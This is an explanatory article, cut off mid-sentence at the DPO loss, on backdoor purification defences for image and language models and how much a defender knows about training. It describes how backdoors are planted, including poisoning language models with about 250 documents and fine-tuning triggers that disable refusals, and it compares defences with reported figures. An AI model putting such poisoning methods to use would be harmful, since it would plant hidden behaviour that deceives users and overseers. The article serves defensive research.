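# Backdoor defences that assume knowledge of how a model was trained, and whether they work in deployment

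## What backdoor purification is and what it assumes about the defender

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs the model works normally, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Backdoor purification means changing a trained model to disable the backdoor while preserving normal performance. Some purification methods reuse the algorithm and the loss (the quantity that training minimises) from the model's original training. A developer purifying its own model has both. Someone who downloaded the model, or received it after several parties had trained it one after another, may have neither, and has more reason to suspect a backdoor.

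The standard image example comes from Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*. They trained a detector of US traffic signs on a dataset to which they had added images of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labelled as speed-limit signs. The model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the added images, a gap that a routine check would probably miss. They then stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

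Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added poisoned documents to the training text, each with a normal beginning followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The trained models wrote gibberish after the phrase and coherent text otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough (100 were not), although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure. They also fine-tuned an existing chat model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present.

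### Three ways in

In both examples the backdoor came in through poisoned data. In this kind of attack, the attacker adds or alters training examples, and someone else, who may be honest, trains the model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) uses a typical threat model (the statement of what attacker and defender know and can do), in which the attacker can change the dataset at will but sees neither the model's architecture nor its loss.

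An attacker may instead control the whole training run, as a company does when a customer outsources training to it. Gu and colleagues assume such an attacker can poison the data, change settings such as the learning rate, or set the returned weights by hand, as long as the model still passes the customer's accuracy check.

The remaining way to insert a backdoor is to tamper with a model after training. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues give the example of someone who modifies a model and posts the "improved" version online. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) studies changes to a trained model's weights that need no poisoned data or further training. A survey, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), treats tampering before release as a supply-chain attack that can survive the recipient's own fine-tuning.

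How a backdoor got into a model affects how far a defender can rely on a description of the model's training. If the only problem was poisoned data, an honest trainer can describe the loss and the training stages correctly. If someone edited the weights after training, the trainer's description can be accurate but omit the edit that inserted the backdoor. If the attacker ran the training, the description comes from the attacker and may be false.

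### Purification as an optimisation problem

Researchers judge a purified model by two numbers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's performance on inputs without a trigger. Starting from backdoored weights θ, the defender looks for new weights θ′ that

minimise ASR(θ′), subject to CleanAccuracy(θ′) ≥ CleanAccuracy(θ) − ε,

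where ε is the drop in accuracy that the defender will put up with. Both measures are counts of right and wrong answers, which gradient-based training cannot minimise directly, so in practice methods work with losses. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *PBP*, a defence for malware classifiers, write the defender's problem as a single objective:

minimise over θ: E[L(f(x; θ), y)] − λ · E[L(f(φ(x); θ), τ(y))]

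Here f is the model, x an input with correct label y, L the loss, φ the function that adds the trigger, and τ(y) the label that the attacker wants. The first term keeps the model accurate on clean inputs. The second is subtracted, so it pushes the model's predictions on triggered inputs away from the attacker's label. λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first.

An invented example shows how the measures work. An evaluator tries two purification methods on a backdoored sign classifier, then tests the results on 1,000 clean images and 500 images of stop signs with the sticker.

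| | Clean images right (of 1,000) | Clean accuracy | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits (of 500) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before purification | 930 | 93.0% | 480 | 96% |
| After method A | 915 | 91.5% | 20 | 4% |
| After method B | 700 | 70.0% | 10 | 2% |

Method B has the lower ASR, but a defender who will accept an accuracy drop of at most two points has to choose method A. Nguyen and colleagues also use a combined score, (1 + fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy) / 2, where a rise in either counts as zero. A scores about 0.95 and B about 0.86, and a method that changed nothing would score 0.5.

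A low ASR doesn't show that the model classifies triggered inputs correctly. After method A, the model no longer reads 480 of the stickered stop signs as speed limits, but the ASR would still be 4% if it now read 180 of those as warning signs. The objective above has the same problem, since it pushes triggered inputs away from the attacker's label without specifying which label they should get. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) sets a stricter goal for language models: the purified model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and ordinary prompts as it did before.

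For text, the definitions of the two measures depend on the attack. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) studies backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. It defines ASR as the share of triggered harmful requests that the model does not refuse, and measures ordinary usefulness separately with a helpfulness benchmark. When Souly and colleagues tested a backdoor that switches the output from English to German, "clean accuracy" meant only that the model did not switch languages without the trigger, so a model could score perfectly and still be bad at everything else.

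There is a larger difficulty, which is that a real defender cannot compute the ASR at all. Researchers can, because they planted the backdoor themselves. The usual assumption, which Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*, state outright, is that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. Every method therefore needs a stand-in for the second half of the objective. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) replaces the unknown trigger with the worst one of limited size:

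minimise over θ the maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ C, of E[L(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

The inner step searches for the change δ that most disrupts correct predictions, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. This protects only against triggers that, like δ, are small additions to the input. A writing style or a sentence structure, both of which Iwahana and colleagues test as triggers, is not obviously such an addition. In place of the unknown trigger, they use a known one to plant a second backdoor, then train that backdoor away, hoping that this also removes the unknown one.

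### Who defends, and with what

A training-time defence acts during training, so whoever trains the model has to apply it. Purification is a post-training defence, which starts from a finished model. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and classed nearly 60% of the methods as post-training and 33% as training-time. Kim and colleagues point out that training-time methods need the possibly poisoned dataset and the ability to monitor and modify the training run. Someone who receives a finished model has neither. In the post-training setting of Iwahana and colleagues, the defender has the model's parameters, but the attacker has the training algorithm and the data.

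Wang and colleagues argue that a user may have to repair a suspect model rather than discard it, because the user may depend on one particular supplier or may lack the original training data needed to retrain.

Many deployments fall between the two settings, because the recipient of a third-party model often fine-tunes it and so controls only the last stage of its training. Fine-tuning for one's own purposes does not reliably remove a backdoor planted earlier. Gu and colleagues retrained the last three layers of their backdoored US sign network from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on the same signs with the trigger, while a network derived from a model without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

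What a defender holds varies a good deal from paper to paper. These are the main items, with what a defence would use each for:

- Weights: the thing that purification changes. A defender without them can at best detect a backdoor or filter inputs. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026), whose defender only queries the model's final part, accordingly aims to say whether a model has a backdoor and which class it affects, and stops there.
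- Architecture: needed to decide which layers or neurons to prune, edit or rearrange. It usually comes with the weights.
- Clean data: used to hold normal performance in place while the weights move. Wei and colleagues gave seven purification methods clean sets equal to 5% of the training data. Images that the model had already seen in training preserved accuracy best but sometimes left the backdoor in. Synthetic or outside images could help the model to forget the backdoor, at a marked cost in accuracy.
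- Training data: used to find the poisoned examples, remove them and retrain.
- Loss: used to continue training on clean data towards the original goal. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, note that most existing purification methods need labelled data, which makes them hard to apply to models that learned without labels.
- Optimiser and schedule (the rule for updating weights, and the size of the steps over time): used to choose steps large enough to dislodge the backdoor and small enough to spare the rest. In *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a learning rate of 0.001 wore the backdoor away gradually over 100 passes through the data, and a rate of 0.1 removed it almost at once. Going on to 0.3 cut clean accuracy in one case from 0.919 to 0.881. The original schedule is thus a sensible starting point but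 need not be the best one for removal.
- Record of stages: used to find an earlier version of the model to fall back on. *Fine-mixing* (2022) resets a share of the suspect weights to their values before fine-tuning and then trains briefly on clean data. A larger share removes more of the backdoor and costs more accuracy. *MBTSAD* (2025) gives the obstacle: if someone has pruned the model, changed its architecture or distilled it into a smaller one, matching earlier weights may not be available.

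Some papers also assume that the defender knows something about the attack, which is separate from knowing how the model was trained. Kim and colleagues assume that the defender has already identified the trigger, and Iwahana and colleagues assume that the defender knows what kind of misbehaviour the attacker wants.

### What "knowing the training method" can mean

Labels such as "white-box" do not establish what a defender knows about training, including whether they know the loss, because papers define them differently. Abad and colleagues use "white-box" for a defender who has the weights, the training algorithm and settings, and the training data, and "grey-box" for nearly everything short of that. Kim and colleagues use "white-box" for access to the weights, and their defender has neither the training data nor the earlier clean model. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision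 Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use it for access to model internals, training data or both.

The claim that a defender knows the training method can mean three different things. One is that the defender controls the training, which means they run it, choose the loss and can change the procedure midway. The defender in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* has this control, but no extra clean samples. A defender who controls training also knows the method, but someone who receives an already trained model can't control how it was trained.

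A more modest meaning is the ability to run the same loss again on clean data. Peng and colleagues require this of their defender, who has a small fraction of clean training samples and can retrain with the original procedure. By this they mean basic methods such as stochastic gradient descent (the standard way of updating weights in small steps) with a cross-entropy loss (the standard loss for classification). Such a defender needs the name of the loss, workable settings, some data and some computing power, but not the original dataset or an account of who did what to the model.

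In the most demanding sense, knowing how a model was trained means knowing every stage in order, including its loss, its data and who was responsible for it. For a language model, the stages can include pre-training on web text, fine-tuning on example answers and then reinforcement learning from human ratings, and Souly and colleagues cite backdoors introduced at each stage. Outside parties may have later merged, compressed or fine-tuned the model again.

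A defender can have one of these without the others. A hospital that downloads an image classifier with a published training recipe can probably run the same loss again, but it did not control the training and cannot rule out a later edit to the weights. A firm that fine-tunes a downloaded chat model controls the last stage of training but may know almost nothing about the earlier ones. In *Plato's Form* (2026), a cleaning service has none of the three. It receives a model from a user whose training provider was the attacker, and it could not observe the training. Much of the disagreement in later sections comes from writers having different meanings in mind.

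## The view that the training method is usually known well enough

Peng and colleagues propose a defence that trains a model again on clean data using its original loss, and they argue that defenders usually know enough about the training method to do this. To support this, they go through the ways a backdoor gets into a model and consider who would be repairing the model in each case.

Peng and colleagues assume that if the backdoor came from poisoned data, the defender is the honest trainer, who chose the loss function and therefore knows it.

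Peng and colleagues give two examples in which the attacker does control the training. One is a public model that turns out to contain a backdoor. Repositories and papers that release models typically describe the training, though in widely varying detail, and a defender can follow the description. The other is an insider who plants a backdoor in an employer's model. Colleagues don't know about the backdoor, but they know the basic training process and can run it again. Peng and colleagues also mention federated learning, in which many devices train one model together by sending updates to a server. A malicious participant can insert a backdoor through its updates, but all the participants normally share one basic training method, so the others know it.

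### From the kind of model to its loss

Even without a description of the training, a defender can infer a lot from the kind of model being defended. A classifier whose outputs, one per class, are read as probabilities was almost certainly trained with cross-entropy.

CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, is another easy case. It has two encoders (networks that turn an input into a vector), one for images and one for captions. To classify a photo, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the caption whose vector is closest in direction to the photo's. This works only if training has brought the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushed those of other pairs apart. Anyone who knows how to use the model can therefore reasonably guess that its developers trained it with a contrastive loss, which is a loss that does this.

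The training method is harder to infer for an image encoder on its own. The encoder might come from SimCLR, which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same picture. It might also be the image half of a CLIP model, or have been trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures. All of these methods produce a network that turns pictures into vectors, and someone who only uses the vectors may be unable to tell which method was used.

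A defender who knows only the loss may not need the other training details. Peng and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes through the data. They purified the classifiers with a rate of 0.02 and a much smaller clean dataset. For CLIP, whose 400 million training pairs are not public, they used a public set of about 120,000 captioned images instead.

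### CleanCLIP

Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, purify CLIP models by running CLIP's own loss on clean data together with one extra term.

CLIP's loss works on batches of N image-caption pairs. Let Iⱼ and Tⱼ be the vectors of image j and its caption, each scaled to length one. ⟨Iⱼ, Tₖ⟩ is the similarity of image j and caption k, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. τ is a learned number that sets how much differences in similarity count. The loss is

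L_CLIP = −(1/2N) · [ Σⱼ log( exp(⟨Iⱼ, Tⱼ⟩/τ) / Σₖ exp(⟨Iⱼ, Tₖ⟩/τ) ) + Σₖ log( exp(⟨Iₖ, Tₖ⟩/τ) / Σⱼ exp(⟨Iⱼ, Tₖ⟩/τ) ) ]

The left-hand sum compares each image's own caption with all the captions in the batch, and the right-hand sum does the same for each caption and all the images. Each fraction is close to 1 when the true partner is much more similar than the others. For example, in a batch of two pairs with τ = 0.1, a dog photo might have similarity 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with the other. The fraction is then e³/(e³ + e¹), or about 0.88, and contributes about 0.13 before averaging. If training raises the similarity with the right caption to 0.5, the fraction rises to about 0.98 and the contribution falls to about 0.02.

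The attacker exploits this pull between paired images and captions by adding pairs in which an arbitrary photo carries a small patch and the caption "a photo of a banana". To lower the loss on these pairs, the model has to move images with the patch towards banana captions. Bansal and colleagues measured the average distance between an image's vectors with and without a trigger, where 0 means identical vectors and 2 means unrelated ones. The distance was 0.4 in a model without a backdoor and 1.62 in a poisoned one. The poisoned model placed the triggered images in their own cluster, largely regardless of what else was in them.

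The extra term compares images only with images and texts only with texts:

L_SS = −(1/2N) · [ Σⱼ log( exp(⟨Iⱼ, Ĩⱼ⟩/τ) / Σₖ exp(⟨Iⱼ, Ĩₖ⟩/τ) ) + Σⱼ log( exp(⟨Tⱼ, T̃ⱼ⟩/τ) / Σₖ exp(⟨Tⱼ, T̃ₖ⟩/τ) ) ]

Here Ĩⱼ and T̃ⱼ are the vectors of automatically altered copies of image j and caption j. This training is called self-supervised because it needs no labels. A link between a patch and the word "banana" does not lower this term, because the term never compares an image with a caption. Bansal and colleagues reason that learning about images and texts separately should therefore weaken the link. The full loss is λ₁·L_CLIP + λ₂·L_SS, with both weights set to 1 by default.

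They tested this on CLIP models trained from scratch on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. For purification, they trained the models for ten passes over 100,000 clean pairs from the same collection, processing about half a percent as many pairs as in the original training. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR on ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes. Accuracy is low throughout because 3 million pairs is very little training data for a CLIP model.

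| Loss used on the clean pairs | Patch: accuracy / ASR | Faint noise: accuracy / ASR | Warped image: accuracy / ASR | Patch on real banana pictures: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purification | 19.1% / 99.9% | 18.3% / 99.5% | 18.8% / 99.2% | 19.3% / 83.6% |
| CLIP's loss alone | 18.5% / 99.8% | 17.8% / 99.0% | 17.9% / 98.0% | 18.4% / 70.1% |
| Self-supervised term alone | 13.1% / 0.9% | 11.1% / 0.5% | 12.8% / 0.02% | 13.4% / 0.9% |
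| Both (CleanCLIP) | 18.1% / 10.5% | 18.1% / 9.8% | 18.7% / 0.1% | 19.0% / 11.1% |

Training the model further on clean data with CLIP's original loss barely weakened the backdoor. The self-supervised term removed it but also reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, and including CLIP's loss prevented most of that drop. In this case, at least, knowing the original loss helps preserve the model's accuracy while the self-supervised term removes the backdoor.

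The clean data matter too. When Bansal and colleagues trained on the poisoned data with the same combined loss from the start, ASR stayed at 88% or higher for three of the four attacks. Cutting the clean set from 100,000 pairs to 50,000 left the patch backdoor with an ASR of 50%. They also tried clean pairs from two other public collections, with λ₂ raised to 8 and a much higher learning rate. Average ASR fell to 10% and 7%, but accuracy dropped from about 19% to 15%.

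Another test is closer to what a user of public models would face. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's released CLIP model on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, to represent an attacker who alters a public model and re-uploads it. The ASR was 94.6%. CleanCLIP, using 250,000 clean pairs, reduced it to 17% and lowered accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. They did this without OpenAI's training data, but an attacker who can try more than once could still use a backdoor that works 17% of the time.

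One of their results fits less well with the idea that a defender needs the original loss. They fine-tuned the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures with plain cross-entropy, which is not CLIP's loss, and ASR fell to zero or nearly zero for all four attacks. Accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 41%, as expected after training on its labels. They suggest that the encoder loses much of what it learned in pre-training, including the backdoor. That may suit a defender who wants a classifier for one task, but CLIP's own loss is more useful to one who wants to keep matching pictures with arbitrary captions.

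### Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity

CleanCLIP is designed for one kind of model. Peng and colleagues wanted a procedure in which a defender can use whatever loss the model was trained with. Their method, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity, builds on two facts about neural networks.

The first fact is mode connectivity. Think of the loss as the height of a landscape in which every point is one setting of all the weights. Networks that separate training runs produce usually lie in different valleys, called basins, and the loss on a straight line between them can be very high. There is usually a curved path, though, along which it stays low. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of the two networks, a standard choice of curve is

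γ(t) = (1−t)²·θ_A + 2t(1−t)·θ_AB + t²·θ_B, for t from 0 to 1

The ends of the curve stay fixed, and training adjusts only θ_AB, a third set of weights that bends the curve. Each step picks a random t, computes the loss of the network γ(t) on a batch of data, and changes θ_AB to lower that loss. After training, every point on the curve is a usable network. At t = 0.4, for example, the weights are 36% θ_A, 48% θ_AB and 16% θ_B.

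An earlier defence, mode connectivity repair, uses clean data to fit such a curve between the backdoored model and a slightly fine-tuned copy, then takes a network from the middle of the curve. Peng and colleagues found that this often fails because both models lie in the same loss basin and the backdoor works along the whole curve. Against one blended trigger on CIFAR-10, the defence lowered ASR only from 99.6% to 99.0%.

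Their remedy uses the other fact, permutation invariance. If two neurons in a hidden layer swap places, and the next layer's weights for those neurons swap too, the network computes exactly what it did before, but its weights form a different list of numbers. In matrix form, the weights W of layer l become P_l·W·P_{l−1}ᵀ, where P_l and P_{l−1} reorder the neurons in that layer and the one before. A defender can therefore make a copy of a model that behaves identically but lies elsewhere in the landscape.

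The defence then runs as follows:

1. For each layer, find the reordering of neurons that makes the copy's activations differ most from the original's, position by position. The copy still has the backdoor.
2. Train a curve between the original and the copy on clean data, and take the network at t = 0.4. The backdoor works at both ends, but no triggered example has shaped the middle, so there the loss on triggered inputs is high. Unfortunately the loss on clean inputs rises as well.
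3. To win back accuracy, reorder the neurons of this middle network so that they match the original's as closely as possible, which brings it back towards the original's basin.
4. Train another curve on clean data, from the original to the reordered network, and again take the point at t = 0.4.
5. Fine-tune the result briefly and repeat the whole procedure, for three rounds in all.

Steps 1 and 2 disrupt the backdoor, and steps 3 and 4 recover accuracy. The reordering requires only the activations on clean inputs. The defender uses the training method's loss to train the curves and to do the brief fine-tuning. This loss is cross-entropy for a classifier, SimCLR's loss for a SimCLR encoder, and CLIP's loss for a CLIP model. For SimCLR and CLIP models, Peng and colleagues used two rounds and t = 0.25.

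They also prove that, under some conditions on the network and the loss, the upper bound on the average loss along the curve is higher when the ends are out of alignment than when they are aligned. This fits the design, but a higher upper bound allows a high loss on triggered inputs without guaranteeing one, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

With 5% of the clean training data, the method brought the attack success rate (ASR) on classifiers below 15%, the threshold for success set in advance, for every attack tested on three datasets. The table shows a few of the results, including the weaker ones. "Zero-shot" means classifying by caption, without further training.

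| Model and test | Loss along the curve | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier, patch trigger | Cross-entropy | 92.6% → 89.2% | 88.7% → 1.9% |
| ImageNet100 classifier, blended trigger | Cross-entropy | 84.9% → 75.9% | 98.0% → 6.4% |
| SimCLR encoder, house numbers | SimCLR's | 72.6% → 66.4% | 99.2% → 3.6% |
| CLIP, zero-shot on STL10 photos | CLIP's | 94.1% → 90.3% | 99.9% → 0.9% |
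| CLIP, zero-shot on Pascal VOC photos | CLIP's | 71.2% → 75.1% | 99.9% → 1.5% |
| CLIP, zero-shot on CIFAR-10 | CLIP's | 70.0% → 41.6% | 99.4% → 1.3% |

The backdoor is removed in every row of the table, but the drop in accuracy ranges from nothing to 28 points. Peng and colleagues attribute the drops on CLIP to the substitute data, 120,000 captioned images that resemble Pascal VOC but not CIFAR-10. If they are right, these defenders knew the right loss function and still seriously reduced accuracy because they lacked the right data.

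They made one comparison that bears on whether the loss has to be the right one. They took two purification methods designed for labelled data, which resemble adversarial training, and applied them to a SimCLR encoder with a simple classifier on top. Both cut ASR, to 12% and 7%, but accuracy on STL10 fell from 76.7% to 30.1% and 21.5%. Their own method, which uses SimCLR's loss, kept accuracy at 71.1%. They suspect that adversarial-style training harms an encoder that learned without labels. The result is suggestive, but the methods differ in much more than the loss, and the purification data differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

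The CLIP experiment supports their view more strongly than they point out. They planted the backdoor by fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder with SimCLR's loss, but removed it using CLIP's own loss. A defender who believed that CLIP's loss had produced these weights would have been wrong about the last stage of training, but the method would still have worked. This is one attack on one model, but it suggests that a defender needs to know the loss that gave the model its abilities but not the one the attacker used.

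Peng and colleagues also tried an attacker who knows the defence. This attacker trains the whole curve between the model and its reordered copy on poisoned data, so that the backdoor should survive in the middle. ASR after purification still stayed under 10% in every such test, none of which was on CLIP. They attribute this to the clean-only training, which steers the defender's curve away from the region that the attacker prepared. (Many reorderings are also about equally good, so the defender's copy may end up somewhere that the attacker did not expect.)

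A defender who cannot tell whether a model has a backdoor would also want to know how the method affects a clean model. It lowered the accuracy of a clean CIFAR-10 classifier by 2 points and that of a clean ImageNet100 classifier by about 3. The method also takes a fair amount of compute. Three rounds of two curves, with 200 passes through 5% of the data for each curve, process as many examples as 60 passes through the full dataset, while the original CIFAR-10 training took 100. Its advantage over retraining is that it needs only a small trusted dataset.

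### Defenders who run the training themselves

A defender who trains the model knows the loss, because they write it, and can act during training instead of waiting for a finished model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* describes a recent defence of this kind, Trapping and Removing, for someone who has to train on data that may contain poison.

Before training, the defender adds a shallow branch to learn the backdoor in place of the main network. The branch runs alongside the main network from the input to the shared final classifier. A trigger is a simple pattern that always appears with the same label, so the shallow branch learns it faster than the deeper main network does. The team measured the size of the training signal that reached each branch. It was equal at the start and stayed equal for clean examples. Within six passes through the data, however,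 the signal from poisoned examples was over 20 times as strong in the shallow branch as in the main network for a patch trigger, and over 1,000 times as strong for some subtler triggers. After training, the defender deletes the shallow branch, which removes the backdoor.

Left alone, the main network would eventually learn the trigger as well. The defence therefore adds four terms to the loss, which push the branches towards different internal features and different predictions, and hold the shallow branch to what it has already learned. It also weights the two branches for each example by their uncertainty:

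w_main = E_main / (E_main + E_shallow)

where E is the entropy of a branch's prediction, a measure of how unsure it is. When the shallow branch has picked up an easy clean example and is confident about it, most of the weight moves to the main network, which then gets its chance to learn that example too. With a fixed half-and-half weighting the backdoor also disappeared, but accuracy against the patch attack was 82%, compared with about 90%.

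On CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.9% to 0% for the patch trigger and from 92.3% to 1.3% for a warping trigger. Accuracy in the patch case fell from 90.5% to 89.9%. Training took 1,332 seconds, compared with 1,052 for ordinary training. The average ASR over five attacks was 91% without the four terms the defence adds to the loss and 0.5% with them. To use this defence, a defender would therefore have to be able to change the loss as well as know it.

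The method also worked when the team fine-tuned a clean pre-trained model on poisoned data. But it relies on control over training, and the defender controls only the stage they run. If the downloaded model already had a backdoor, it would be in the main network from the start, and the method would probably not remove it.

Controlling the training doesn't guarantee success either. Bansal and colleagues adapted to CLIP an older defence that is meant to detect poisoned examples during training and make the model unlearn them. It detected about 65% of the examples with a patch, but only 3 of the 1,500 in which the patch was on real banana pictures. ASR stayed above 88% for all four attacks. So a trainer may still need to purify the finished model.

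### What the proponents concede, and what they leave out

The limitations these papers acknowledge mostly concern attacks and accuracy. Bansal and colleagues expect that their work could prompt attacks designed to survive CleanCLIP, and they assume the attacker has no control after poisoning the data. Trapping and Removing excludes attackers who control the training and leaves more complex triggers to future work. Peng and colleagues name lost accuracy as their method's limitation. They also assume that the backdoor is in the weights of a standard architecture, which rules out malicious components built into the network. They do not count the need to know the training method as a limitation.

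However, their argument about poisoned data shows only that someone honest knows the loss, and they assume that this person is the defender. *ODPure* (2026), a defence for models that locate objects in images, also assumes that the attacker poisoned the data, but its defender is a customer of an online service who can only send in images and see the boxes and scores that come back. Even if the people who trained the model know everything about the loss, this customer can't use that knowledge without the model's weights.

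The argument from published papers works best when the model is the one that the paper describes. Bansal and colleagues consider an attacker who fine-tunes OpenAI's model to add a backdoor and puts it back online. OpenAI's paper accurately describes the original training but doesn't cover this fine-tuning. CleanCLIP still removed most of the backdoor. However, their tests covered only models originally trained with CLIP's plain contrastive loss, so they don't show how well the method works on models whose original training was different.

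A defender can infer less from a model's type if the model went through several kinds of training. The classifiers, SimCLR encoders and CLIP models in these experiments each got their abilities from a single loss, so a defender can infer that loss from the type of model. A chat model usually goes through several stages of training, and a defender can infer from its type only that the first stage trained it to predict the next word, not which later stages followed or what losses they used. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Peng and colleagues tested a model of this kind.

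## The view that the recipient of a third-party model cannot know it

Many papers on backdoor defence assume a defender who has received a finished model and knows little about how it was trained. *BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defends a text classifier that comes straight from the attacker, and the defender is "unaware of its origins, including training datasets and schedules". *Mutual Information Guided Backdoor Mitigation for Pre-trained Encoders* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2024) covers image encoders from third-party platforms "with unknown training schedules". In *NBA* (Ying and Wu, 2024), a customer has outsourced the training and has "no details about the training process and attack methods". *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) defends game-playing agents and calls the attacker's training procedure "inaccessible". *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*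 (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) lists the most unknowns, and its user receives a language-model agent and nothing else.

All of these defenders still have something to work with.

| Work | Model received | What the defender does not know | What the defender still has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Text classifier | Training data, schedule, trigger, target label | A small clean validation set; the model's internal activations |
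| Han and colleagues | Image encoder | Training schedule | The weights; clean images equal to 4% of the pre-training data |
| Ying and Wu | Image classifier | Training process, attack method | The weights; a small clean dataset |
| Guo and colleagues | Agent for two-player games | The attacker's training procedure | Control of the agent; the game, with its observations and rewards |
| Huang and colleagues | Language-model agent | Trigger, malicious response, poisoned examples, fine-tuning procedure | The weights; any training data the defender can make |

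Some of these methods bring knowledge of the training back in. Han and colleagues train a new encoder, starting from random weights, to imitate the suspect one. They minimise

L = L₀ + λ₁·L₁ + λ₂·L₂

where L₀ is the distance between the two encoders' output vectors on clean images, L₂ compares which parts of an image each layer responds to, and L₁ is the standard contrastive loss. All the encoders in their paper came from contrastive learning, so L₁ is the kind of loss that produced the suspect encoder in the first place. The method works well. Against one attack it cut the average ASR from 97.7% to 8.1% with no loss of accuracy. But its defender has a sample of the pre-training data and uses a loss of the right type, which is a good deal more than "unknown training schedules" suggests.

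Guo and colleagues' defender is in a similar position. In reinforcement learning an agent learns to maximise its total reward, so anyone who has the game and its rewards knows the goal of normal training. They use this knowledge to find the trigger, which in their setting is a sequence of moves by the opponent. They train an opponent whose reward is the negative of the suspect agent's reward, and treat any moves that make the agent's performance collapse as a probable trigger. They then train the agent further on a mixture of normal games and games with those moves. The defender can do this without knowing that the attacker built the agent by having it imitate two policies, one that plays to win and one that fails quickly.

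Ying and Wu's customer has a different problem, which is that the clean dataset may well come from the supplier they have reason to distrust. Users often get this dataset with the network so they can check that it works.

Yi and colleagues come closest to assuming nothing about training. They leave the weights alone and correct the model's activations as each input passes through, without using the original training loss. They measure each neuron's normal range on clean text, then flag inputs that push unusually many neurons outside it. For flagged inputs, they force each neuron's activation into an interval made as narrow as possible without losing much clean accuracy. Over four datasets and four kinds of trigger, their method scored a triggered text as more suspicious than a clean one about 96% of the time, compared with 86% for the best earlier method.

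*The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) makes few assumptions, but it does assume that the model learned the backdoor through supervised fine-tuning, meaning training on example answers. It assumes this whether the backdoor came from an attacker who uploaded the model, an attacker who poisoned web pages, or a user who included poisoned data by accident.

### Missing records and false ones

One argument for this view is that there may be no record of the training. This is most obvious for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of weights trained on top of a fixed base model. According to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), public hubs such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of community-made adapters. Users download them, merge them into a base model and deploy the result, often after no more than a quick check. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*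 (2026) concludes that the adapter file is often the only thing a user can vet.

Another argument is that the supplier may be the attacker, as in Yi and colleagues' threat model, and may lie. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who trains a language model on the sum of two losses. One keeps the model useful, and the other ties trigger words to outputs the attacker has chosen. A supplier could lie about this training just by leaving out the second loss, since the first was really used.

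How much a supplier's half-true account of training matters depends on how the defender uses it. Peng and colleagues' method might work just as well, because it only has to run the normal loss again on clean data. A defender who uses the account to decide that the model is safe, or to choose an earlier version to fall back on, would be badly misled, and the account is hard to check.

### One model with several training methods

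Even with complete records and an honest supplier, there may be no single "original loss" for a defender to reuse, because a deployed language model has usually been through several kinds of training. Suppose a small firm wants a model to answer customers' questions about its software.

A large AI developer starts by pre-training a model on web text. The loss is

L_pre = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₍<t₎)

which is low when the model gives a high probability to each word (strictly, each token) given the ones before it. The firm sees the weights and perhaps a technical report that describes the data in broad terms. A backdoor could enter through poisoned web pages, or through someone who alters the model and uploads it again under a similar name.

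The developer then trains the model on example conversations, which is called instruction tuning. The loss has the same form, but the sum covers only the words the model is supposed to write, not the user's. The firm may learn from the model's name that this stage took place, but it rarely sees the examples. Poisoning some of them is the obvious way to insert a backdoor. In *Simulate and Eliminate*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied the share of poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set and found that 0.5% was enough for an ASR close to 100%.

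Preference training comes next. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to favour the better ones. One common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the loss

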